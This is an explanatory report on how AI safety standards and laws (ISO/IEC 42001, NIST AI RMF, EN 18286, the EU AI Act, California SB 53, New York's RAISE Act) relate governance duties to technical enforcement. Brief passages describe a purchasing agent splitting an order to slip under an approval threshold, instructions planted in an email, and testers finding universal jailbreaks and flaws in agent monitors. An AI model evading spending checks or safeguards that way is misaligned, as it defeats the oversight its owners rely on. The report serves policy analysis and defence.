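# Governance and Technical Enforcement in AI Safety Standards

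## Governance and technical enforcement as two layers of a safety standard

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety standards set requirements for building, testing and running AI systems so that they do less harm. Some requirements apply to the organisation, which must adopt a policy, name the people responsible, assess risks and keep records. Others apply to the AI system and restrict what it can do, for example through access limits, automatic checks and shutdowns. An organisation can meet every organisational requirement while its system runs without any of these restrictions.

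A company might let an AI agent (a program that plans a task and carries it out with software tools) buy supplies under a written policy that requires a manager's approval for every purchase above 5,000 euros. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) uses the same threshold in a worked example. The policy takes effect only through people, who have to configure the agent to follow it and read the invoices. A manager can discipline whoever let an unapproved order for 40,000 euros through, but only after the money has gone.

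Suppose the payment system also checks for approval. When the agent submits an order above the 5,000 euro threshold, the system checks for an approval token, a digital record that ties a named manager to that order. If there is no token, the system blocks the payment and logs the refusal, regardless of why the token is missing. The agent may have misread the policy, a supplier may have planted misleading instructions in an email, or an employee in a hurry may have told the agent to skip the step.

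The policy belongs to the **governance layer**, which consists of the requirements that bind an organisation, covering its policies, responsibilities, risk processes, records, disclosure and review. The payment check belongs to the **technical enforcement layer**, which consists of the mechanisms that limit or change what a system does, whatever its users or operators intend. Both the manager's sign-off and the payment check are controls, meaning specific measures that carry out a requirement. The payment check is also a runtime control, because it acts while the system is running. A rough test for technical enforcement is whether the measure would still work if everyone at the company forgot the policy. The payment check passes this test because the payment system would still reject the unapproved order.

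The check still depends on the governance layer. Somebody has to decide that 5,000 euros is the right threshold and who may approve more. Somebody also has to read the log, because the agent could split a 40,000-euro purchase into nine small orders that each pass the check. Whoever administers the payment system can raise the threshold, so the company needs a rule for that person too.

Engineers can put a similar check in front of other tools. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a proxy, a program that sits between an agent and its tools. The proxy ties each call to a known agent, applies the owner's rules, and blocks the call if either step fails. It can apply rules only to the actions and data fields that a tool's connector exposes. If a payment connector passed on the amount but not the currency, the proxy could not reliably enforce a 5,000-euro limit,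 because the amount might be in yen.

### What a standard is and who writes it

A standard is a document that sets out requirements, and methods that support them, agreed by expert consensus. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the best-known international standards. Eunews' *Technical standards for businesses* (2026) describes how Europe's three recognised bodies divide the work: CEN covers most sectors, CENELEC covers electrical technology, and ETSI covers telecommunications and information technology. The experts who draft the standards come from industry, public authorities, universities, trade unions, and consumer and environmental groups. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. A European standard takes six years on average, and in October 2026 the European Commission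 proposed a reform to cut that to four.

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that drafters choose their verbs with care. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. If a clause states that a payment system *should* reject unapproved orders, a company is still free to build one that pays them.

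It matters who the drafters are because they settle such details. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman and argued that a few large companies dominate the AI work. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission described standardisation as a private, market-driven and consensus-based activity and said it had no power to interfere in the technical content. When the group asked for the affiliations of the JTC 21 experts, the Commission answered that it held no documents indicating them. The Ombudsman called for more openness on 27 November 2026 (European Ombudsman, 2026, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*).

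Standards also differ in what they cover. A management-system standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, covers how an organisation runs its processes. A company could follow such a standard by giving its purchasing agent an accountable owner and reviewing the risks every year. A product standard covers the properties a product must have and how to test them, and could require the payment check itself. A test-method standard covers only the measurement, such as how many unapproved orders a tester sends and how the tester disguises them, and may leave the pass mark for someone else to set.

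Within any of these documents, an individual rule can prescribe a process, a result or a technique. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, give examples of each. The EU's AI Act prescribes a process when it requires providers of high-risk systems to run a risk management system, in which they look for hazards, estimate how likely and how severe they are, and choose what to do. The European Commission has prescribed results for medical tests that detect HIV or the virus that causes COVID-19, including the number of experiments, the metrics to record and the thresholds a test must exceed. IEC 61508, a standard for the safety of electronic control systems, prescribes techniques. Its users assign a safety function one of four levels according to the risk, and a table lists the measures for that level.

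These categories do not match the two layers exactly. A process rule can produce a working safeguard if it requires the company to find the hazard, choose a control and test it. A technique rule can concern only staff, such as one requiring a second engineer to review each change. The test for any rule is whether a company could comply with it and still leave the system able to do the harmful act.

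### How a standard gains force

A standard is not binding by itself, but a customer can write it into a contract, so that a supplier who ignores it is in breach. A certification body can also audit a company against it and issue a certificate that buyers ask for. Brundage, in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, adds pressure from insurers, from investors who check a company before lending to it, and from government procurement, though he prefers a US federal law that fines companies for violating specific safety and security standards. He treats the standard, the incentive to follow it and evidence of compliance as separate needs. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) puts more weight on markets and describes standards as turning abstract technical risks into financial ones that insurers, investors and buyers can price.

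EU law can give a standard legal weight without making it compulsory. Since 1985, EU product laws have set "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards, and *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* traces the AI Act's design to that tradition. The Commission first sends the standards bodies a request listing the legal provisions to cover. It sent one for AI in 2023 and an amended version in 2025. JTC 21 writes the draft while Commission officials attend as non-voting observers, and national standards bodies then vote on the text. A standard written in response to such a request is called a harmonised standard. The Commission reviews it against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette.

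That citation creates the **presumption of conformity**, which means that a provider that follows the cited standard counts as meeting the matching legal requirement. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the burden then shifts to public authorities to disprove conformity. The provider still has to comply with the law, but it can point to a shared method instead of making its own argument, which an assessor would have to examine line by line. A provider may instead rely on a specification without a citation, but according to Smith's *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance*, it must then document for itself how the specification connects to the law.

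Under Article 40 of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity with the Act's requirements only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". The Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, including logging, human oversight, robustness, cybersecurity and quality management. The first to be cited was EN 18286, on quality management, and Digital Policy Alert dates its legal effect to 14 October 2026. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), it gives a presumption for Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management systems. The Act's first presumption therefore concerns how a company runs itself. The logging standard, which concerns a property of the system, was still a draft in July 2026, as iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) shows.

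**Conformity assessment** is the check that a product or organisation meets its requirements. Under EU product law, the routes range from internal control, where the maker does the checking, to full quality assurance, which involves an outside body. Makers of some products may choose internal control if they have applied harmonised standards. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 say that choosing internal control does not take a product out of the AI Act's high-risk class. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* calls this the most significant clarification for companies' operations.

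### Surface and enforcement

Customers and journalists usually learn about a safety programme from its policies, reports, labels and certificates. These make up its **surface**, the part outsiders can see. The surface-versus-enforcement framing is a way to examine how much of the surface has a working mechanism behind it. The surface is smaller than the governance layer, because an internal review board may do good work that nobody outside hears about. A sound payment check may also be invisible to outsiders.

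The terms for these two layers are not settled, and several authors draw much the same distinction in other words. In *Beyond Task Success*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) describe a "governance-to-action closure gap", a mismatch between what governance requires and the point in a system where something can block, rewrite or approve an action, or prove afterwards what happened. They based the idea on a comparison of twenty-four sources that they selected and coded by hand, so it is a reading of the literature and does not measure how common the gap is. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) borrows a distinction from aviation software certification between a check that is present and one that is adequate. For example, an instruction to review outputs before accepting them counts as present, and becomes adequate once it also specifies the review criteria and what to do when an output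 fails.

*Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) uses the term "attestation deficit" for organisations that have policies but cannot produce auditable, tamper-evident proof of enforcement in the time a regulator allows. One survey it cites found that half of organisations could not assemble a complete record of AI access within one business day. Proof of enforcement is separate from enforcement itself, since a company might check payments reliably but keep poor logs, or keep excellent logs but have no check that could stop a payment. Some organisations also lack the policies themselves. In an IBM study the paper cites, 68% of organisations that had suffered a data breach had no AI governance policy to enforce.

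Some classifications separate governance from technical enforcement without identifying a gap between them. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) puts documentation and disclosure in a different category from operational measures such as testing and incident response. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates disclosure and published commitments under one heading. Under another, the top tier requires both intervention arrangements and records of actual interventions, so an emergency stop that has never been used earns less credit than one that has.

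### Technical and legal enforcement

Lawyers and engineers use "enforcement" for different things, which causes confusion. Legal enforcement is action by a regulator or court against an organisation that breaks a rule, while technical enforcement acts on the system. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi compare governance approaches in a table that lists enforcement as "voluntary" for the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST, "audit-based" for ISO/IEC 42001, and "penalty-based" for the AI Act. The table lists it as "real-time automated" for their own proposed system, which they have not yet tested. Only this last entry describes a mechanism that could stop a payment, since the others describe why a company might choose to install one. *Distributional AGI Safety* uses the word in the institutional sense too, for oversight by governments and by licensed private auditors and insurers.

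Breaching the AI Act's high-risk duties can cost a company up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*. Those duties do not start until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay partly to the late arrival of harmonised standards. An agent that buys office supplies falls into neither group, so its owner would probably follow a standard for it voluntarily or because a contract requires it.

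Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* reports that an Italian decree in force since 30 September 2026 introduced criminal penalties for failing to adopt required technical safeguards or human oversight in high-risk AI systems. The threat of prosecution gives managers a strong reason to install the payment check, but only the check itself can stop an unapproved order when it arrives.

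### Two claims about the layers

The distinction leads to two claims. One is that governance supports technical mitigations (design features or mechanisms that make a harm less likely or less severe) but does not implement them. Koch argues that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its agent still lacks meaningful runtime controls. He relied on public summaries of the ISO standards, not a clause-by-clause review, so his argument needs checking against the requirements themselves. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) likewise treats governance as a supplement to technical risk mitigation. It also describes how technical practices shape governance, as governments and companies turn existing ones, such as model evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), into formal requirements. Most of the frameworks setting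 these requirements dated from 2025, and the report judged it too early to tell whether they would work.

Bisconti and Galisai argue that standards can join governance and technical enforcement. In their account, a legal duty to manage risk stays a general principle until someone breaks it down into tasks, documents and checks that a company can carry out and an auditor can inspect, and a standard can do that. Pouget and Zuhdi give the main reason for doubt. Engineers can verify conventional software piece by piece, but they have to judge most machine-learning systems by testing, which is a poor guide to behaviour in new situations. Pouget and Zuhdi think this is why many AI standards concentrate on governance processes, transparency and human control and stay vague on technical specifications.

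The two layers are relatively easy to join for the purchasing agent, because the payment check inspects an order without having to interpret the model that produced it. A clause that joined them would require the payment system to reject any order above the threshold that lacks a valid approval, describe a test in which someone submits such orders, and state how many the system may accept.

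## What AI management-system standards require and where they stop

The best-known texts on how an organisation should manage AI are ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and EN 18286, the European standard on quality management. Each covers much more than risk, but the steps from an identified risk to a safeguard show most clearly what a company has to build.

Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, and its own tests show that the tool marks down people who have taken parental leave. The company could retrain the model without data on career breaks. It could also make the tool hold each rejection until a recruiter has opened the application and confirmed the decision. This hold is technical enforcement, although a hurried recruiter could still confirm every rejection without reading much. The cheapest option is to add a sentence to the manual asking recruiters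 to watch for the problem, but that has no effect if nobody reads it.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It requires a company's top management to adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The company must then set objectives, train staff, audit itself and correct any problems it finds. It must also carry out an AI risk assessment and a separate impact assessment, which covers an AI system's consequences for individuals, groups and society.

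The company first sets criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. If the parental-leave problem is unacceptable, the company chooses how to treat it and which controls it needs. It compares those controls with Annex A, a reference list of 38 controls, to check whether it has overlooked a necessary one. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding those in the annex. Finally, management approves the treatment plan and accepts the remaining risk.

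Most entries in Annex A concern policies, roles, documents and processes. The entry on event logs comes closest to requiring a property of the system itself. The company decides at which stages the system keeps logs, but these must include the time when it is in use. No entry would oblige the company to lock rejections. A company may also exclude an entry if it can justify doing so, or design its own controls. It must apply the controls necessary to treat the risk, but it judges which ones those are.

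The process produces many records, including the policy, both assessments, the statement of applicability, the treatment plan and the results of internal audits. Internal auditors check these records first. A company that wants a certificate also hires a certification body, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for those bodies. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's official quality portal, Portail Qualité, lists ISO/IEC 42006 as a published standard.

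An auditor can object if the company skipped the assessment or never introduced a control it had listed. If the company listed only the sentence in the manual, and management knowingly accepted the remaining risk, the auditor has little basis in the text for demanding a lock. For this requirement, Koch is right that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its system lacks runtime controls.

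### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary, and NIST offers no certification against it. It groups 72 outcomes under four functions. "Govern" covers policies, roles and culture, "Map" covers the system's context and risks, "Measure" covers testing and tracking, and "Manage" covers the response to those risks. An organisation picks the outcomes that matter to it and can write a profile comparing where it stands with where it wants to be.

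Under Map, the company with the ranking tool would record who uses the tool and whom it could harm. Under Measure, it would choose metrics for bias and document the results. Under Manage, it would plan and document a response to each high-priority risk. NIST lists four possible responses: mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept the risk. A company could therefore document the parental-leave problem, accept it and still be using the framework as NIST intended. NIST deliberately doesn't prescribe a risk tolerance, the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear.

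Two of the outcomes concern the system itself more directly. The one under Measure is that the organisation has shown that the system is safe, that any remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and that the system can fail safely. The one under Manage is that the organisation has mechanisms to override, disengage or deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. A company that took the second outcome seriously would need a working off switch, but it would have to decide for itself what triggers the switch, who may use it and how quickly the system must stop.

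The records are whatever documentation the organisation keeps for each outcome. No outside body routinely checks them, though a customer or a regulator may ask to see them.

### EN 18286

The European standard has a legal role that the other two lack, because following it gives a presumption of conformity with part of the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) is the draft that went out for public comment ("prEN" marks a draft European standard), and the final text may differ in places. The draft applies to providers of any size. It defines quality as meeting the AI Act's requirements, and notes that quality in ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, also includes what customers expect.

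A provider has to write a strategy for complying with the Act and make a specific role responsible for approving risk control measures. It also has to monitor its systems after sale and report serious incidents to the authorities. The deadline is two days for incidents involving critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious incidents.

The provider keeps two sets of records. One describes its quality management system, applies to all its AI systems and is written for auditors. The other, the technical documentation, describes each AI system in detail. Authorities and notified bodies, the independent assessors that EU governments designate, can ask for both. For recruitment tools, however, the AI Act lets the provider do the conformity assessment itself, so the first outsider to read the records might be an official investigating a complaint.

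Several clauses of the draft apply to the parental-leave risk. Clause 8.1 requires the provider to run a risk management system, for which it can use a separate draft standard, prEN 18228, "in whole or in part". The resulting measures feed into the requirements for the AI system, which must be complete, unambiguous and verifiable. The provider then writes a test plan with numerical limits or other verifiable acceptance criteria. It tests the system before sale and keeps the evidence. After sale, it tracks whether the risk measures work, partly through feedback from the people affected.

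This goes further than the risk-treatment clause in ISO/IEC 42001. A provider that chose the lock would have to specify it, test it and keep proof that it worked. But the provider still chooses between the lock and some other measure, and it sets the limits for its own tests. If it decided that applicants who took parental leave may rank up to 5% lower than comparable applicants, a gap of 4% would pass the test. Equality law would still apply, but separately from the standard.

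An annex to the draft of EN 18286 matches the standard's clauses to the articles of the Act. According to the annex, clause 8.1 meets the duty to have a risk management system only if that system complies with Article 9, the Act's article on risk management. A provider following EN 18286 therefore still has to show in some other way that its risk process complies with Article 9.

The obvious route is prEN 18228. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), its May 2026 draft, is based on product safety and sets out the risk process that the Act requires, including the testing. According to the German technology association VDE, the standard ranks inherently safe design first, then protective measures, then user information and training. For the ranking tool, retraining would come first, then the lock, then the manual. A provider that only added the sentence to the manual would have to explain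 why it could not use a higher-ranked control.

The ranking narrows the choice of safeguard but leaves open how much risk may remain. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". The requirement that began in the quality management standard therefore still lets the provider set the level.

### Protecting people or organisations

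In 2024 the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, published *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a policy brief by seven authors writing in their own name. The brief argues that existing international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisations using AI, while the AI Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. This difference affects which measures count as treating a risk. For example, a company that defines the risk as lawsuits from rejected applicants can treat it by buying insurance, which leaves the applicants no better off.

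The paper also criticised international standards for looking at organisations more than at products. This criticism fits ISO/IEC 42001 better than the first one, because the standard sets almost no requirements for the AI system itself. It does not leave people out, since it requires a company to assess consequences for individuals and society.

The brief also sets out criteria for standards that support the Act. They must contain actual requirements, because a document made up of guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity. These requirements must be clear enough for providers to apply and assessors to check, though the brief warns that a large number of abstract ones would be counterproductive. Standards should also cover a product's whole life, apply across sectors, keep up with techniques such as generative AI, and fit together as a set.

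The paper makes more specific recommendations on testing, logging and cybersecurity. Providers should show through testing, with suitable metrics and thresholds, that their risk-management measures work. A logging standard could require a minimum set of data, such as timestamps, software versions and user actions. A cybersecurity standard should set objectives mainly for the whole system, because nobody can expect fixes to a single component, such as the model, to work perfectly.

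The European Commission gives a similar reason for not relying on ISO/IEC 42001. The international standard helps a company set up an AI management system, but its goals and definitions do not match those of the quality management system the Act requires, so the Commission asked for a new standard.

The drafters still borrowed a good deal from ISO/IEC 42001. An annex to the CEN-CENELEC draft matches most of the draft's main clauses to clauses in that standard, and the passage on documenting failures to meet a requirement is identical. The main change is in the purpose. The drafters defined harm to include interference with a person's fundamental rights, and they tied quality to the Act. This answers the first JRC criticism but only partly answers the second, because EN 18286 leaves most of the detailed product requirements to other standards.

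### The order in which the AI Act's standards have arrived

Most of those other standards are not yet final. By July 2026, JTC 21, the European committee for AI standards, had published 18 documents and had 35 in development, according to Portail Qualité.

EN 18286 was the first to get through public enquiry, the stage in which national standards bodies and other interested groups comment on a draft. The enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. CEN and CENELEC had just changed their procedure to save time. Under the decision described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), an AI standard can skip the final formal vote if the enquiry goes well, and comments from the enquiry are left for the next version. CEN and CENELEC called this exceptional and temporary. It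 gets a standard out sooner but risks publishing faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. The citation followed in October. CEN-CENELEC's announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, describes the standard as a framework for governance, life cycle control and documentation.

The standards that cover the AI system itself in more detail are further behind. Drafters finished a version of the risk management standard in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the enquiry, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The enquiry opened in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* gives a planned publication date in March 2027. The German consultation did not close until 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management*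 (2026). The cybersecurity standard has the earliest planned date, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, and iTeh Standards lists the logging standard for the end of May 2027.

| Subject | Document | Latest known stage | Planned publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 | Published July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Enquiry opened 7 May 2026 | 12 January 2027 |
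| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry opened 7 May 2026; German consultation closed 11 November 2026 | 30 March 2027 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry opened 28 May 2026 | 30 May 2027 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development, July 2026 | No date listed |
| Robustness | Planned in 2025 as part of prEN 18229-2 | Unclear | No date listed |

Robustness is the hardest requirement to match to a standard. In October 2025 the drafters planned a two-part standard, with logging, transparency and human oversight in the first part and accuracy and robustness in the second. Luxembourg's list of July 2026 has separate parts for logging, transparency and human oversight, but none for robustness. ISO and IEC have published a series on the robustness of neural networks, but an international standard does not by itself carry a presumption of conformity.

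The delays led the EU to postpone its high-risk duties. These were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. A recital in the compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) cites the delayed preparation of standards as a reason.

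Mondaq explains that the postponement covers providers' duties as well as the requirements for their systems. Those duties include having a quality management system, so the first presumption of conformity relates to a duty that does not yet apply to anyone.

The new timetable is still tight. The Commission took about three months to cite EN 18286 after its adoption. If the logging standard appears at the end of May 2027 and the Commission takes as long to cite it, providers of recruitment tools will have about three months to apply it before their duties begin. A tool already in service on 2 December 2027 will come under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. Companies therefore have some reason to launch before that date and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

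### A count across 21 governance instruments

Franklin (2026), in a forum post titled *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, tried to measure how much governance texts in general require. Franklin scored 21 texts against 29 types of risk in eight domains, choosing the texts for prominence, geographic spread and relevance to the most advanced AI. They include the AI Act, the NIST framework, the Bletchley Declaration (an international statement on AI risk) and the AI company Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

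A score of 0 means that the text does not address the risk, and 1 means that it only mentions it. A text earns 2 for specific requirements, guidelines or recommended practices, and 3 if audits, penalties, licensing or oversight bodies back them up. The average over all 609 combinations of instrument and risk type was 0.64. Grouped by domain, which leaves 168 combinations, the scores fell as follows:

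| Score | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not addressed | 58% |
| 1 | Mentioned only | 30% |
| 2 | Specific provisions | 10% |
| 3 | Provisions with enforcement | 2% |

The 2% is three or four combinations, almost all of them in the AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act. Alignment and control (keeping AI systems to their intended goals and under human direction) had the highest average of any domain (1.04), and economic risks had the lowest (0.30). Company policies scored higher than the law on some technical risks. For example, Anthropic's policy scored 2.3 on alignment and control, while the AI Act scored 1.3. Franklin also found that AI agents acting on their own did not fit any of the 29 types, and concluded that no existing instrument dealt with them coherently.

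The percentages need careful reading. Franklin reports no second scorer, so it is unclear how far another reader would have agreed. The domain scores are averages such as 1.3, and the post does not explain how Franklin sorted them into four whole-number groups. The results also depend on which instruments were included. A declaration of principles will rarely score above 1, so adding a few more would lower the average even if the laws stayed the same. A law on online platforms will score 0 on many risks it was never meant to cover.

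The study also scores legal or institutional enforcement, not technical enforcement. A score of 3 means that a regulator, auditor or similar body backs the provision. A rule requiring a working lock on rejections would score only 2 without such backing, while a rule requiring an annual report could score 3 if it carried a fine. The count supports the narrower conclusion that most of these texts contain little specific about most of the risks on Franklin's list, but it cannot show how many of the specific provisions lead to a working safeguard.

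### Why drafters leave the technique open

EN 18286 does not name safeguards, with good reason, because it has to cover every kind of high-risk system and a safeguard that suits one can be harmful in another. A lock that blocks decisions until a person confirms them makes sense for job applications, but in a device that detects falls by elderly people, it could delay the alarm when someone is injured.

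In the draft's own example, a maker of fall detectors may rely on a technical solution developed in-house, provided that the solution rests on an in-depth risk assessment and the maker documents how it meets the Act. According to Smith, the drafters deliberately left this open. They avoided binding references to other standards so that a company could meet the quality management requirements without committing itself to particular technical methods. Even the JRC paper, which favours more prescriptive standards, accepts that a standard does not have to prescribe risk treatments for every AI system. It makes the same allowance for human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity.

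This is a sound reason for a standard not to specify the technique, but it does not justify leaving out the result. A standard could let the provider choose between retraining and a lock, and still require a test showing that applicants who took parental leave rank the same as comparable applicants, within a stated margin. The JRC paper calls for something close to this, with explicit requirements on processes and outcomes and clear criteria for testing. The draft risk management standard ranks the controls and requires providers to verify them, but it lets the provider set the margin.

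A horizontal standard, which applies across all sectors, may be the wrong place to set that margin, since no single figure could suit both a ranking tool and a fall detector. According to the JRC paper, standards for particular sectors or types of system were expected to add such detail where necessary. JTC 21 has drafts on evaluating computer vision, and ISO and IEC have one on language processing. None of the main drafts on Luxembourg's list is specific to recruitment.

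## What disclosure and published safety frameworks contribute to safety

Auditors and officials receive most of the records that ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 call for. Developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models also publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities they test for, the results that would worry them and the precautions they would then take. In *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) counted at least 12 companies with such a framework, a number that had more than doubled in 2025. They also found that it was often uncertain how well current safeguards prevent harm.

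Any safety benefit from publishing a framework comes from what the developer does while writing it or what people do after reading it, because publication itself does not change the AI system.

### How disclosure can reduce harm

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to run a filter that stops its chatbot from helping people make biological weapons, and publishes a summary of how it tested the filter. A researcher who reads the summary might notice that every test was in English, try similar requests in Korean, and find that the filter misses most of them. This disclosure makes the public safer only once the developer fixes the filter.

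*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which outsiders found faults in AI companies' safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI gave government testers in the UK and the US access to non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that flag harmful requests and answers. The testers found several ways around them, including universal jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many subjects), and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. A staff member at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. All these testers had access that a published document would not have given them, so the cases are better evidence for giving outsiders access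 than for publishing frameworks.

A published promise also gives the authorities something to enforce. If the developer switched the filter off to cut costs, somebody would first have to find out, probably a tester or an employee, since the change wouldn't be visible on the company's website. A prosecutor would then have to bring and win a case. Even then, the developer might pay the fine and delete the promise, unless a court ordered it to restore the filter or further fines would cost more than running the filter.

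Buyers and insurers can act without a court. A hospital could refuse to buy the chatbot, and an insurer could charge more to cover it. To do so on the basis of the test summary, they would have to understand it and compare it with other developers' summaries, which is difficult if each developer tests with different attacks. The developer would then improve its filter only if it decided that the lost business mattered more than the cost. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that developers may improve their practices to look "best in class" beside a more responsible competitor.

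Disclosure can help even if nobody outside the company reads it. To write the summary, an employee has to ask how well the filter works, and may discover that nobody tested it in other languages. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. However, the employee who writes the summary may have no say over the product, so a manager who does must delay the release or pay for more work on the filter.

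### What the laws in California, New York and the EU require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

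SB 53 requires the framework to cover ten subjects. The developer must describe how it "approaches" applying mitigations, but the law does not specify which mitigations are required or how well they must work. Once the developer has published its framework, failing to follow it violates the law. A developer that promised to block 95% of a fixed set of dangerous requests would be in violation if its filter blocked only 80%. If it had promised only "appropriate safeguards", a prosecutor would struggle to prove that the same filter broke the promise. The law therefore gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague.

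Other parts of SB 53 make it easier for someone to take the next step. With each new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report violations. This matters because they are the most likely to know that a filter is off. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

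New York's legislature originally passed a stronger law, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), known as the RAISE Act. It required large developers to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm" before deploying a frontier model, and banned deployment if it would create such a risk. Lawyers would have argued over "appropriate" and "unreasonable", but a court could have ruled against a developer with a poor filter even if the developer had kept every promise in its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) pointed out that SB 53 lacked these duties.

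New York dropped both duties before they took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment making those changes on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced the original text with a version much closer to SB 53. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten subjects and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The new text also lowered the maximum penalties and removed an explicit provision for court orders against violators. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

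New York has created bodies that could act on what developers disclose. A new state office will receive their reports, and a research centre at Binghamton University will help it review their frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November 2026. Illinois will also require independent audits. In New York, Hochul is considering requiring kill switches to isolate or shut down an out-of-control advanced model, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). Unlike the current duties, this would require a technical safeguard regardless of what the developer had promised.

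CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to mitigate their risks, and that the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying. The Code's safety and security chapter sets out a process that developers who sign it must complete before putting a model on the market. They identify the model's systemic risks (large-scale risks from the most capable models), analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If not, they add safety or security mitigations and assess the model again.

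The Code ties this process to decisions about the model. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), Measure 4.2 makes developing, releasing or using a model depend on whether its risks are acceptable. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) summarises Measure 5.1 as requiring mitigations that keep the risks acceptable throughout the model's life. This goes further than SB 53, because a developer could not comply just by describing a weak filter accurately. But developers write and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk, much as providers do under the draft risk management standard for high-risk systems.

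Disclosure under the Code goes mainly to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. A developer must give the office its full, unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. At least once a year, the developer must also assess whether the framework is adequate and has been followed, including any lapses and the reasons for them. The framework must describe who is responsible for overseeing and managing risks, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains. This makes it more likely that someone with authority over the product will deal with a lapse.

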